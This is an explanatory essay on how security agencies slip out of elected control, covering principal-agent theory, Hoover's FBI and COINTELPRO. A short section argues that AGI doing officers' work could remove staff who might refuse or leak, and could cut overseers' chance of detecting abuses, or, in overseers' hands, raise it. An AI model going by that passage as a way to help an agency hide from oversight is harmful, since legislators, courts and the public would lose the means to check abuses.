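# Security agencies beyond elected control, and what AGI could change

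## What elected control of a security agency is, and how it is lost

A security agency is a state body that gathers secret intelligence or protects internal security. In the United States the best known are the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Pakistan's main agency, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), formally answers to the prime minister but in practice is part of the military establishment. Besides collecting information, some agencies carry out covert action, which is secret activity intended to change events or harm a target.

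Elected control is the ability of elected leaders and legislatures to know what an agency does, direct it, and punish disobedience. The overseers include presidents, ministers, attorneys general, legislators, judges and inspectors general (officials who investigate an agency from inside the government). These overseers have sometimes failed. From 1956 to 1971, J. Edgar Hoover's FBI ran secret programmes, known as COINTELPRO, to disrupt domestic political groups, and elected governments in Pakistan have struggled to direct the country's intelligence agency, the ISI. Artificial intelligence that could do the work of an agency's officers and analysts would change the conditions under which elected control holds or fails.

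### Why secrecy makes supervision hard

Governments keep secret services to find some threats before anyone acts on them. In *The Liberals and J. Edgar Hoover*, a study of the FBI, William Keller (1989) describes internal security as preventive work, because the agency has already failed once a saboteur has damaged a nuclear plant or an assassin has killed a politician. This gives officials a reason to ask for exceptions to ordinary law. Soon after the Supreme Court restricted wiretapping in 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised his attorney general to keep listening to people "suspected of subversive activities", arguing that it would be too late to act after the sabotage. Keller observes that officials who reason this way investigate broadly because they would rather be too thorough than have to explain why they missed an assassin.

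A democracy relies on secret agencies to defend an open society. *Making Intelligence Accountable* (Born and Leigh, 2005), a handbook drawn from the oversight laws of democracies on several continents, treats this paradox as the main reason intelligence services need outside control. When an ordinary department goes wrong, pupils, patients and taxpayers notice and complain. Few people outside a secret agency can see when it goes wrong, yet it has powers that most departments lack, such as opening letters, entering buildings covertly and using false identities.

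Overseers also depend on the agency to tell them how much danger there is. *Agency Theory*, a paper on civilian control of African armies, compares the military adviser to a car mechanic. The owner cannot tell which repairs the car needs, and the mechanic earns more by recommending expensive ones. The comparison fits an intelligence service at least as well, because secrecy makes its claims harder for outsiders to check than a mechanic's.

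### The ordinary controls

Democracies use much the same set of controls over their security agencies, and each control depends on something that secrecy can remove. One is a legal mandate, which sets out an agency's purpose and powers. It works only if the law is specific enough for an outsider to show that the agency has overstepped it. Britain's domestic service, MI5, long relied on an administrative directive from 1952. In *Harman and Hewitt v UK*, a case under the European Convention on Human Rights, that directive proved too weak a basis for surveillance and file-keeping, because it was not legally binding and did not make clear how officers would use their discretion. Parliament gave MI5 a basis in statute with the Security Service Act 1989.

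Legislators control an agency's budget by refusing money or attaching conditions to it, but this works only if they can see all of the agency's money. Hidden accounts and businesses that the agency runs for its own income defeat this control.

Elected leaders appoint an agency's director and can dismiss them. Born and Leigh want the appointment open to scrutiny outside the executive, preferably with the opposition taking part. Australia's prime minister, for example, has to consult the leader of the opposition before recommending a head for the foreign intelligence service. Born and Leigh also want the law to specify the grounds for dismissal, so that a minister cannot threaten a director into doing political favours. But rules that protect an honest director from a partisan minister also protect a director who defies a proper order. The power of dismissal also does not restrain a director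 if using it would do the leader too much harm.

Reporting duties require an agency to tell ministers and legislators what it is doing and to ask before taking sensitive steps. In Canada, the director of the security service must consult the ministry's senior official before applying to a judge for a surveillance warrant. Reports help only if they are true and complete, so overseers need some way to check them, such as access to files, an inspector general or an auditor. Ministers also need some distance from daily operations. Born and Leigh warn that a minister who takes part in them can no longer act as an outside check.

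Courts authorise intrusive measures in advance and hear complaints afterwards. But most people under surveillance never learn of it, so they cannot complain. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Democratic and effective oversight of national security services* notes this problem in its account of recommendations by the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner. The press can expose what the official overseers miss, but only if somebody talks or leaks a document.

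Nearly all of these conditions concern information that the agency itself holds. Born and Leigh regard political culture, the media and public opinion as the last safeguards, and do not claim that better statutes would be enough.

### Two different failures

Born and Leigh say the aim of oversight is to have services that are "insulated from political abuse without being isolated from executive governance". An agency can fail by being open to political abuse or by being isolated from the executive, and Keller has a name for each outcome. *Intelligence and the rationalization of domination* (2011), a chapter on surveillance agencies around the world, explains that Keller sorts agencies by their relation to the rest of the state and by whether they only gather information or also act against their targets.

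| | Gathers information only | Also disrupts its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the government | Domestic intelligence bureau | Political police |
| Chooses its own aims | Unstable case | Independent security state |

A domestic intelligence bureau works within powers that legislation specifies and limits. Ministers control it, its policies are public, and it collects information mainly to support criminal prosecutions. A political police serves the political interests of whoever governs and aggressively pursues the government's opponents. Legislators and judges have little control over it, but it may respond very readily to the president or prime minister. In an independent security state, the agency's own administrators choose its enemies and methods, and their goals may differ from those of the country's leaders. Keller considers a fourth type, an independent agency that only watches,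 to be temporary, because an agency with some freedom from control tends to take up disruption too.

The political police and the independent security state can look alike to their victims, because both use informers and forged letters. A political police commits abuses on the orders of an elected leader, so the remedy is to strengthen the people who can refuse or expose that leader: judges, legislators, the opposition, and officials with protected jobs. When an independent security state commits abuses, it is disobeying elected leaders, who need more knowledge of the agency and more power to remove its chiefs. A reform that helps with one of these problems can worsen the other. For example, the power to dismiss any intelligence official at will makes it easier for a president to control a disobedient agency, but also to use the agency to persecute rivals.

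Real agencies mix the types. Keller concludes that in the two decades after 1950 the FBI came to resemble both a political police and an independent security state, with the middle 1960s as the turning point. Keller also argues that this change could not have happened without the steady support of American liberals, who delegated the work to the FBI because they preferred a professional bureau to Senator Joseph McCarthy's public hunts for communists. Keller built the models from only one agency in one liberal state. *Intelligence and the rationalization of domination* adds that they need more work before they fit militarised countries with weak constitutions, a caution that applies to Pakistan.

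### Why an agency obeys

Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who knows more about the work and has somewhat different aims. Employer and employee are the usual example. *Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) applies this idea to civilian control of the American military, using "working" to mean that soldiers do what civilians want and "shirking" to mean that they do not. An army that energetically pursues its own aims is therefore shirking. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) points out that officers who stall or leak to the press to defeat a policy are shirking too.

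In Feaver's account, soldiers decide whether to obey by estimating how likely civilians are to notice disobedience and then to punish it. The estimate of punishment distinguishes the theory from most principal-agent models, which assume that a principal who catches a cheating agent will punish automatically. Owens summarizes the American evidence. When Harry Truman, an unpopular president, fired the popular General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, officers learned to expect punishment, and they largely complied for the rest of the Cold War. In the 1990s civilians watched the military closely, but it shirked anyway, partly because officers doubted that Bill Clinton would punish anyone. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares MacArthur with General Colin Powell, who helped defeat Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, to work out when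 civilians punish disobedience and when they let it go.

One inequality captures the core of this, as a deliberate simplification and not as Feaver's own full model. An agency departs from its orders when

G > p × q × L

G is the agency's gain from departing, p is the chance that overseers detect the departure, q is the chance that they punish it if they detect it, and L is the size of the penalty.

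Suppose a director values an unauthorised wiretapping programme at 10, and the loss from dismissal and disgrace, L, is 100. If the chance of discovery, p, and the chance of punishment once discovered, q, are both 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25, and the director doesn't start the programme. If the agency keeps the records in a file that only a few trusted officers can open, so that p falls to 0.1, the expected penalty drops to 5 and the programme goes ahead. It would also go ahead if discovery were certain but the president feared the director so much that q was only 0.05. Threatening worse penalties is an awkward substitute for raising p or q. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.5, L would have to double to 200 just for the expected penalty to equal the gain.

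Nobody can measure these quantities, and an agency is not a single rational decision-maker. Professional honour, which Feaver counts among the soldier's preferences, lowers G in the inequality, while a sincere belief that the nation is in peril would raise it. Closer monitoring may also have side effects. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expect commanders who see their autonomy disappearing under new monitoring technology to bargain harder over the resources a president commits to a crisis.

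A more serious limit is that Feaver confines the theory to countries where the military accepts that civilians may punish it, since elsewhere an attempt at punishment can set off a coup. *Agency Theory* disputes this restriction, arguing that the framework still shows how far control has broken down and that regional bodies such as the African Union can supply some of the punishment that a weak government cannot. It concedes, however, that the Union's action against Mauritania did not reverse the 2005 coup.

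The inequality also covers only disobedience. When a president orders the FBI to harass a rival and the FBI complies, the agency is following orders, so raising p and q inside it will not help. The president's calculation then matters instead. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes delegation in a democracy as nested, with the public delegating to the government and the government delegating the use of force to the military. A leader who misuses an agency is shirking towards the public, and courts, legislators and voters have to detect and punish the misuse.

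### Five sources of independence

An agency becomes freer to act on its own when p, q or L falls, or G rises. Five causes of such changes recur in the histories of the FBI and the ISI.

1. Vague legal authority. Overseers can hardly prove a breach of a mandate that amounts to "protect national security". The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, stressed the "subjectivity and flexibility" of that notion in a report excerpted in Statewatch's *EU: Report on the democratic oversight of the security services*.
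2. Control of information about its own acts. An agency that writes, files and destroys the only records of what it does largely sets p for itself.
3. Leverage over overseers. A director with damaging knowledge about politicians, or with a public reputation they dare not attack, can survive discovery, because q is low.
4. Backing from outside the elected chain of command. An army or a foreign ally can protect an agency's chiefs from punishment, or make the punishment painless.
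5. Its own loyal staff. Secret programmes need people to run them, and any of those people may refuse or talk. Officers whose careers and convictions tie them to the director do neither.

### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does essentially all human cognitive work at or above expert level. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay that opposes building AGI, Anthony Aguirre defines it as a single system that combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling almost any kind of problem) and intelligence (being good at mental work), each at least at the level of the most capable humans. Aguirre finds the common phrase "human-level AI" too loose because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities.

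For a security agency, the combination of generality and autonomy matters. Generality would let one system replace the translator, the analyst and the wiretap clerk, and autonomy would let it run an operation without an officer at every step. The agency would then have fewer people who might refuse orders or reveal what it does, so p would fall. But overseers with equally good systems could read every file that a parliamentary committee has never had time to open, and p would rise. An agency that acts on its own and an agency that an elected leader misuses need separate answers to the question of whether AGI would make security agencies more independent or easier to control. A system that carries out every order adds to the power of whoever gives the orders, whether that is the agency's director or the president.

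## How J. Edgar Hoover's FBI became hard to direct or remove

J. Edgar Hoover became head of the FBI, then called the Bureau of Investigation, in May 1924 and ran it until he died in May 1972. He served under eight presidents, four from each party. An attorney general told him in his first week what the Bureau must not investigate, but by his last years a president who wanted him to leave would not force him out. In *The paradoxical life of J. Edgar Hoover, with Beverly Gage* (Kabaservice, 2022), an interview about her biography of Hoover, the historian Beverly Gage argues that he stayed because presidents, Congress and the public wanted him there. The popular explanation is instead that he blackmailed politicians with secret files.

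### Stone's limit and Roosevelt's instructions

The Bureau had a poor reputation in 1924. A few years earlier it had taken part in the Palmer Raids, in which Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer ordered the overnight arrest of some 10,000 immigrants as supposed anarchists and revolutionaries. The new attorney general, Harlan Fiske Stone, told Hoover to limit the Bureau to "investigations of violations of law", to stop concerning it with people's political opinions, and to act only under the direction of Stone or an assistant attorney general. Hoover had headed the department's intelligence division during the raids, but he agreed to disband its successor and persuaded Roger Baldwin of the American Civil Liberties Union that he had played an "unwilling part" in them. Baldwin wrote to Stone that "we were wrong in our estimate of his attitude".

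Stone had set his limit by instruction rather than by law, so a president could undo it in a conversation. The main source for what followed is the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of a Senate inquiry that obtained about 110,000 pages of government documents. In August 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Hoover for "a broad picture" of fascism and communism and their effect on the country's economic and political life. That wording comes from Hoover's memorandum, and Hoover is also the only source for the attorney general's approval. The Bureau had apparently not waited for permission, because Hoover briefed Roosevelt at the same meeting on communist designs on the dockers', miners' and newspaper unions.

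By 1938 the Bureau was looking for subversive influence in the steel, coal and clothing industries, schools and universities, newspapers, trade unions, youth groups and the armed forces, and among black Americans generally. Hoover advised against asking Congress for a law to cover this work, "in order to avoid criticism or objections". Roosevelt's written orders were confusing and narrower than the work. His order of June 1939 covered espionage, counterespionage and sabotage, but also matters "potentially" involving them. In a statement that September, he gave the Bureau's task as investigating espionage, sabotage and breaches of the neutrality laws, but also asked local police to send it information about "subversive activities", a phrase nobody defined. Four months later Hoover told the House Appropriations Committee that the September statement let the Bureau investigate "any other subversive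 activities", though the statement had not specifically authorized this.

The Bureau interpreted its mandate as broadly as it could. It told field offices to report the members of German and Italian societies, including purely social ones, and to obtain the subscription lists of foreign-language newspapers. In 1941 agents investigated the League for Fair Play, which supplied speakers to Rotary clubs and schools, and found no sign of communism. The Bureau investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) for at least 25 years, even though an agent had reported in 1941 that it tended to "steer clear of Communist activities". By 1960 FBI headquarters had opened about 432,000 files on subversion. By the Bureau's own estimate, the Communist Party's membership had peaked at 80,000 in 1944.

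Later presidents confirmed the broad reading. In July 1950, on Hoover's recommendation, Harry Truman issued a statement that put the FBI in charge of investigating "subversive activities" and attributed this authority to Roosevelt's directives, which had not used that language. A member of Truman's staff called it "the most inscrutable Presidential statement I've seen in a long time". Dwight Eisenhower repeated Truman's statement in 1953. The Bureau was not disobeying these presidents, who received its reports, could see how far it had gone, and never told it to stop. But because there was no agreed limit, an attorney general who objected to an investigation had no clear rule to cite.

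### The list that Biddle tried to abolish

The Bureau disobeyed Attorney General Francis Biddle much more clearly in 1943. In 1939 it had begun the Custodial Detention List, which named people the government might arrest if the United States entered the war. The Bureau chose them for their "strong Nazi tendencies" or "strong Communist tendencies". The list had some merit, since it was meant to let the government judge suspects one at a time. Hoover opposed the mass internment of Japanese Americans in 1942.

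Biddle's predecessor, Robert Jackson, had created a unit in the Justice Department so that someone outside the Bureau would check the names. Hoover protested that the unit would leak information and endanger informants' lives. After five months of negotiation, the department ordered the Bureau to hand over its dossiers. In return, the department promised not to reveal informants without the Bureau's consent, and not to act against anyone on the list if that might interfere with an investigation.

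On 16 July 1943 Biddle ordered the department and the Bureau to abolish the list. He found no legal authority for it, and judged the evidence inadequate and the standards defective. He also rejected the principle behind it, because he thought nobody could work out how dangerous a person was "in the abstract", without reference to time and circumstances. The department's job, he wrote, was to investigate people who might have broken the law, which was the same rule Stone had set in 1924.

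Hoover kept the list and told field offices on 14 August that it was now called the Security Index. They were to keep it "strictly confidential", never mention it in reports, and discuss it with nobody outside the Bureau except military intelligence. The FBI justified this by saying that Biddle had cancelled only the danger ratings that the Justice Department's unit had assigned. That is hard to believe, because an official who honestly read the order that way would have had no reason to hide the index from the attorney general. According to *Attorney General Biddle Orders FBI to End Detention List*, a short history of the episode, the people listed for detention included Roger Baldwin, who had vouched for Hoover in 1924.

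The FBI had deceived an attorney general in 1943, but in March 1946 Hoover told a later one, Tom Clark, about the index. Clark's department did not punish him. It began planning for mass arrests under a suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, and deliberately kept the plan from Congress. In 1950 Congress passed the Emergency Detention Act, which set a stricter test for detention and gave detainees a right of appeal to the courts. Attorney General J. Howard McGrath told the Bureau to ignore the act and carry on as before, according to a Bureau document. McGrath's two successors agreed, so the Bureau was now helping attorneys general evade Congress.

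The Bureau still did not tell the department everything. It tightened the criteria for the Security Index, which shrank from 26,174 names in 1955 to 12,870 by 1958. But it moved the people it removed to a second list, the Communist Index, and the Church Committee found no indication that the Bureau told the department. In 1960 the Bureau renamed the second list the Reserve Index and widened it to cover teachers, writers, lawyers and others who might "aid subversive elements" in an emergency. The list included the novelist Norman Mailer and a professor who had praised the Soviet Union in class. After Congress repealed the detention act in 1971, the Bureau kept a list of people it considered dangerous under a new name, the Administrative Index, this time with the department's permission.

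### Wiretaps, microphones and break-ins

In 1934 Congress made it unlawful to "intercept and divulge" a communication. Roosevelt made an exception for national defence in May 1940, but required the attorney general to approve each wiretap. His memorandum, which Attorney General Edward Levi later quoted to the Church Committee, also asked for as few wiretaps as possible and, "insofar as possible", only on foreigners. Robert Jackson, then attorney general, argued that officials could listen as long as nobody passed the contents outside the government. His successors relied on this argument until 1968, though no court ever accepted it.

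The Bureau generally asked for approval, but attorneys general gave it on weak grounds and then lost track of the taps. In 1941 Biddle approved a tap on the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce while writing that there was "no record of espionage at this time". In 1946 Clark asked Truman to renew Roosevelt's authorisation, but left out the sentence about foreigners and added a reference to subversion at home. Truman signed it, and when his staff later noticed the omission, he decided to let the authorisation stand. Approvals had no expiry date before 1965, so a tap on an official of the Nation of Islam, a black separatist movement, ran from 1957 to 1965 without renewal. In 1961, however, the Bureau tapped the home of Lloyd Norman, a *Newsweek* reporter, before it asked Attorney General Robert Kennedy for permission.

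Hidden microphones were more intrusive, since they pick up everything people say in a room and agents often had to break in to plant them. In 1952 McGrath refused to authorise microphones that involved trespass, because the Constitution bans unreasonable searches. In 1954 the Supreme Court condemned police who had put one in a suspect's bedroom. But soon afterwards Attorney General Herbert Brownell allowed the Bureau "unrestricted use" of trespass to install microphones in the national interest. For the next eleven years, the Bureau decided where to put them without needing approval for each one.

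Hoover misled his superiors about the Bureau's use of hidden microphones. In May 1961 he told the deputy attorney general that the Bureau used them "on a restricted basis", and mentioned only Soviet agents and Communist Party leaders. Three months earlier the Bureau had bugged a hotel room to record a meeting between Congressman Harold Cooley and representatives of a foreign government. The Bureau later counted 266 secret entries that agents had made from 1960 to 1963 to plant microphones in intelligence and security cases, and another 270 in criminal cases.

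Katzenbach, who succeeded Robert Kennedy as attorney general, told the committee in 1975 that it was "extremely tenuous" to read Brownell's memorandum as permission for bugging on this scale (*Testimony of Nicholas deB. Katzenbach*). Brownell's word "unrestricted" gives the Bureau a better case than Katzenbach allowed, at least where national security was really at stake, but it is much harder to justify bugging in the criminal cases this way. In March 1965 Katzenbach required the attorney general's approval for microphones as well as wiretaps, with a new authorisation every six months.

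The Bureau had no permission for burglaries to copy or photograph documents, which agents called "black bag jobs". It did not ask for outside authorisation because, according to an internal memorandum of 1966, the technique was "clearly illegal". Hoover or his deputy, Clyde Tolson, approved each burglary in a memorandum that went into a "Do Not File" folder for later destruction. The field office kept its own record in a safe until an inspector had checked it, then destroyed that too. Using memory and surviving files, the Bureau listed at least 238 burglaries committed against at least fourteen domestic groups between 1942 and 1968, and it admitted that the list was incomplete. The Church Committee found no indication that any attorney general knew of the burglaries.

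Katzenbach also said that when a superior did ask about a practice, the Bureau treated it as authorised if any attorney general had ever approved it in any circumstances, or had received a memorandum from which he might have guessed at it. Some memoranda disguised the source, so that a "highly reliable informant" could be a microphone. In 1966 a Supreme Court case exposed one of the Bureau's bugs, and Hoover and Katzenbach quarrelled over whether the Justice Department had known about such methods. Katzenbach concluded that Hoover's resentment made it impossible for him to go on as attorney general, and he left the post even though he had the formal power to fire Hoover.

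### The political files

The Bureau sent political information to the White House under every president from Roosevelt to Richard Nixon. The examples in this table for the first five presidents come from the committee's documents, and Gage described the Nixon wiretaps to Kabaservice.

| President | What the Bureau did |
|---|---|
| Roosevelt | Received from the White House the names of people whose telegrams had opposed his defence policy |
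| Truman | Sent more than 175 reports from electronic surveillance of a former Roosevelt aide |
| Eisenhower | Reported on Eleanor Roosevelt's and Justice William O. Douglas's social contacts with foreign officials |
| Kennedy | Tapped three executive officials, a congressional staff member, a lobbyist and a Washington law firm |
| Johnson | Searched its files for information on Senator Barry Goldwater's campaign staff and spied on the 1964 Democratic convention |
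| Nixon | Tapped White House staff and journalists at the request of Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger |

The FBI was acting as a political police force. Presidents asked for some of this work, and Hoover volunteered the rest. It also left the Bureau with a written record of what each administration had asked for or accepted.

Hoover kept the most sensitive papers in his own office. *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File* (Theoharis and Schipper, 1990) describes a collection he began soon after becoming director. Papers in the Bureau's central files were indexed, and Congress could subpoena them. An unindexed paper in Hoover's office did not officially exist, so he could destroy it safely. When he died, the file held 164 folders and about 17,700 pages. It included damaging information about John Kennedy, the Democratic presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson, the under-secretary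 of state Sumner Welles and others, along with records of illegal break-ins and politically motivated wiretaps.

The Official and Confidential file passed into the FBI's records in 1972. Helen Gandy, Hoover's secretary since 1918, destroyed a second collection, the Personal and Confidential file, in the weeks after his death, as he had told her to. She testified in 1975 that the file was strictly personal. Theoharis and Schipper doubt this, because a few months before he died Hoover had moved eight folders out of it that all concerned official business. One described the "Do Not File" procedure for break-ins. Another recorded the Bureau's attempts to get Supreme Court Justice Abe Fortas to help with a case before the Court. Hoover had also told Attorney General John Mitchell that he put many of their memoranda in the personal file to keep them from the Bureau's clerks. By July 1975 the Bureau's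 inspectors had investigated what happened to the office files, and the FBI sent their findings to the Church Committee.

These records show that Hoover collected damaging information and let some politicians know he had it. In February 1961, weeks after Robert Kennedy became attorney general, Hoover sent him a note about a woman who claimed to have once been engaged to Kennedy's brother, the president. In November 1963 he sent another, about a group that planned to publish allegations about the president's private life. The committee's account mentions no demand in either note. Kennedy could have taken them as a helpful warning or as a reminder of how much Hoover knew, so calling them threats is an inference. Hoover did not have a scandal on everyone who mattered, and the story that he ruled Washington that way is legend. Gage told Kabaservice that he had such material in some cases and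 not in others, but that a politician who believed he had it would behave the same way. Because the personal file is lost, the surviving papers cannot rule out explicit blackmail.

### Support in Congress and among the public

Hoover's support in Congress allowed him to defeat a president without using a secret against him. In 1947 Truman set up a programme to check the loyalty of federal employees, and he wanted the Civil Service Commission to do most of the investigating. An aide noted that Truman was "very strongly anti-FBI" on the question and afraid of creating a "Gestapo". Hoover threatened to withdraw from the work if he had to share it. Truman predicted that Hoover would "get this backward looking Congress to give him what he wants", and added, "It's dangerous." He asked Congress for $16 million for the Commission and $8.7 million for the FBI. Congress voted $3 million and $7.4 million,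 which raised the Bureau's share of the funding from 35 to 71 per cent. That November the White House announced that the FBI would conduct all loyalty investigations.

Congress could have used its control of the Bureau's budget to restrain it. Hoover described his domestic intelligence work to the House Appropriations Committee every year, mostly off the record, and Katzenbach pointed out that its members had ample chance to question him. Katzenbach thought that a congressional investigation of the FBI was politically impossible while Hoover lived, because Hoover would have denounced it as an attack on law and order, or even as communist-inspired.

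Overseers had to ask the Bureau itself whether the threat justified its work. When Truman's commission on employee loyalty asked a senior FBI official how he knew that communist infiltration of the government was "substantial", he declined to give details. The commission then asked to hear from Hoover, but Attorney General Clark came instead, and the commission received a memorandum saying that the number of subversives was not yet serious but that even one was a serious threat. William Sullivan, a former head of the FBI's intelligence division, later testified that the Bureau chose its words to exaggerate. He said its reports emphasized communist "attempts" to influence a group because reporting the results would have meant admitting that the attempts nearly always failed.

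According to Keller, liberals began delegating internal security to the FBI in 1936, under Roosevelt. By 1950 they were trying to make communism in government a routine matter for the FBI rather than an electoral danger. Keller thinks the size of the threat mattered less than political leaders' agreement that it was large. The Communist Party's decline supports this view. The Bureau had thoroughly infiltrated the party, and many members left after the revelations about Stalin in 1956, yet the party remained a main reason for widening the Bureau's programmes into the 1970s. Truman's experience fits the argument less well, because he was a liberal president who tried to limit the Bureau and lost to a Congress he considered reactionary. Liberal support may have been necessary, as Keller claims, but a good deal of the pressure came from conservatives.

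Hoover also had a staff that was unlikely to resist him. He kept his agents outside the civil service so that he could choose men like himself, and he drew many early officials from his own university and college fraternity. The fraternity honoured the Confederacy, and throughout his career Hoover resisted pressure to hire more black agents. Because agents had no job protection, he could demote, transfer or dismiss them at will. Katzenbach recalled that Hoover did not tolerate complaints to the attorney general and discouraged the attorney general from dealing directly with agents in the field. This left an attorney general who suspected wrongdoing with almost nobody inside the Bureau to ask.

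### Why presidents kept him

Hoover was due to retire at the start of 1965, when he turned 70, but in May 1964 President Lyndon Johnson signed an executive order exempting him indefinitely from the compulsory retirement age. From then on, a president could have ended Hoover's career just by withdrawing the exemption, without accusing him of anything. Directors now serve a single ten-year term.

Nixon came closest to removing Hoover. The two had been friends for years, but they quarrelled once Nixon was president, and Nixon wanted to ease him out. Gage gives several reasons why he held back. Besides their long history, Hoover was still popular, especially with conservatives whose support Nixon needed, and he held the logs of the wiretaps on White House staff and journalists. Nixon worried that Hoover would bring down "the whole temple" if forced out. In 1971 Sullivan and an assistant attorney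 general moved the wiretap records from the Bureau to the White House. Hoover was still director when he died in May 1972.

Gage argues more broadly that Hoover had a base of support like a successful politician's. Roosevelt gave him new powers over crime and subversion, and the Bureau quadrupled in size during the Second World War. Liberals preferred him to McCarthy, while conservatives admired his anti-communism and his moral lectures. In her view, the secret files were one source of his power but not the only one.

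Accounts from people who had to deal with Hoover mostly support her. When Truman privately predicted defeat in 1947, he blamed Congress and did not mention any secret. Katzenbach said that no attorney general could expect to win a public fight with a national hero, and that the Justice Department could not do its work without the Bureau's cooperation. He had an interest in saying so, since it excused his own failure to find out what the Bureau was doing. The Church Committee, however, blamed attorneys general for not asking. As late as 1972, the attorney general did not know whether the FBI had any guidelines for domestic intelligence. Attorneys general who insisted on something specific sometimes got their way. Jackson obtained the dossiers, Katzenbach introduced his microphone rules, and his successor, Ramsey Clark, repeatedly refused requests to wiretap domestic political targets.

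But Hoover's popularity depended partly on secrecy. The public did not know about the Bureau's burglaries, and his reputation collapsed within a few years of his death, once the abuses became public. He also worked to protect his image. When a civil rights council in Knoxville accused the FBI of racial discrimination in 1960, the Bureau searched its files on the council's board members and sent the attorney general allegations dating back to the 1930s. People who gossiped about Hoover's private life at Washington parties could expect a visit from an agent. He hid much from his superiors, including large parts of COINTELPRO and of the campaign against Martin Luther King.

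Popularity therefore explains most of Hoover's career better than the files do, because it accounts for his victories over people who had no known reason to fear exposure. The files matter more at the end, when Nixon worried about papers on wiretaps that he and Kissinger had requested, a detail the blackmail story tends to miss. A president who used the Bureau against his critics gave its director evidence of what he had done, and then could not dismiss the director without risking its release.

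## How COINTELPRO ran for fifteen years without outside approval

The FBI began COINTELPRO in August 1956 and ended it in April 1971. The name is short for "counterintelligence program". Counterintelligence normally means protecting a country's secrets from hostile spies, but the Bureau used its methods against American citizens, so "covert action" is a better description. The fullest account is the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff study that drew on more than 20,000 pages of Bureau documents and the testimony of the agents in charge. Hoover personally approved all the programmes, but the Bureau never produced an explicit authorisation from a president or an attorney general for any of them.

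### Why the Bureau began in 1956

The agents who ran the first programme said they started it because they could no longer prosecute communists. The Smith Act of 1940 had made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, and prosecutors had used it against the Communist Party's leaders. The head of the COINTELPRO unit testified that Supreme Court rulings had left the act "technically unenforceable".

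The Court decided the Smith Act cases in 1957, a year after the programme began, so those rulings cannot explain why it started, though they may help explain why the Bureau kept it going. The committee's staff suggested that the agents were thinking of a 1956 decision, in which the Court sent a case against the party back to a federal board because government witnesses had given tainted testimony.

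Another, more practical reason was that the Smith Act trials had exposed more than 100 of the Bureau's informants. At conferences in 1956, agents recommended a formal programme partly to make up for the loss. Field offices had been harassing communists for years whenever they saw a chance, and headquarters now wanted to coordinate the work. The Bureau thought its wartime methods had worked against foreign agents, and it had evidence that the Communist Party had taken part in Soviet espionage until the late 1940s, so using the same methods against American communists seemed a small step.

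Each later programme began when the public was alarmed and the Bureau thought ordinary policing had failed. Local police in the South would not cooperate against the Ku Klux Klan, a violent white supremacist movement. Riots broke out in black neighbourhoods in the summer of 1967, and in 1968 university administrators refused to call the police on student protesters. Agents felt the country expected them to do something. The unit chief recalled that people he met socially were glad to leave communism to the FBI. But the Bureau never asked Congress for a law authorising the work.

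### The five programmes

| Programme | Dates | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party, USA | 1956–71 | Party members, and from 1960 also people and groups that the Bureau thought communists influenced |
| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | A small Trotskyist party, its youth group and their allies in the antiwar movement |
| White Hate | 1964–71 | 17 Klan organisations and nine others, including the American Nazi Party |
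| Black Nationalist | 1967–71 | Civil rights and black separatist groups, and from late 1968 the Black Panther Party |
| New Left | 1968–71 | Student and antiwar groups |

The Communist Party programme accounted for 1,388 of the 2,370 actions that headquarters approved. In March 1960 the Bureau extended it to organisations that communists might join, which came to include the NAACP and a local scout troop. The Socialist Workers Party programme had only 45 approved actions. The Bureau had no evidence of espionage by the party, and later conceded that the party had never engaged in organised violence. In the letter that began the programme, the Bureau complained that the party promoted its views openly by "running candidates for public office".

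The Bureau applied its later labels loosely. It classed the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), Martin Luther King's nonviolent civil rights organisation, as a black nationalist "hate group". The agent in charge of the New Left programme could define its target only as "more or less an attitude". In practice, the programme covered most antiwar groups and a student who carried an obscene sign to protest against the censorship of a campus newspaper.

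The White Hate programme kept mostly to its original list of targets, which the Bureau attributed to its well-placed informants. It is the easiest of the programmes to defend, because Klansmen were murdering civil rights workers. The agents involved thought it was very effective, though the unit chief admitted that they might eventually have succeeded without covert methods. None of the Bureau's witnesses thought the New Left programme had generally worked.

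### From a field office's proposal to a result

In January 1970 the FBI's St. Louis office proposed sending an anonymous letter to the husband of a local activist. She led a branch of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and was an officer of ACTION, a biracial civil rights group. Two informants had reported that her husband was asking suspicious questions about her and the black men in ACTION. Although the informants did not know whether she had done anything wrong, the office wanted to confirm the husband's suspicions, hoping that a "marital tempest" would deprive both organisations of a leader.

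Field offices needed approval from headquarters for every COINTELPRO action. A supervisor in Washington reviewed each proposal and sent a recommendation up the hierarchy. Only the assistant director in charge of domestic intelligence or someone above him could approve it, and proposals often went to Hoover himself. The New Left supervisor said that when he judged letters to spouses, he asked how much a separation would disrupt the movement, and then, "is it worth it?" Headquarters cared most about avoiding "embarrassment to the Bureau", so agents wrote anonymous letters on stationery from ordinary shops.

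The husband received the handwritten letter. In June the St. Louis office reported that the couple had separated and that the letter had "contributed very strongly" to the separation. When the committee's staff later asked the wife whether ACTION had been violent, she could recall only that someone had once spat in a communion cup and that members sometimes swore.

Field offices usually reported results every ninety days and had orders to count an action as a success when in doubt. Even so, they claimed results for only 527 actions, or 22 per cent of those approved. Agents who reported a good result often received a letter of commendation or an award.

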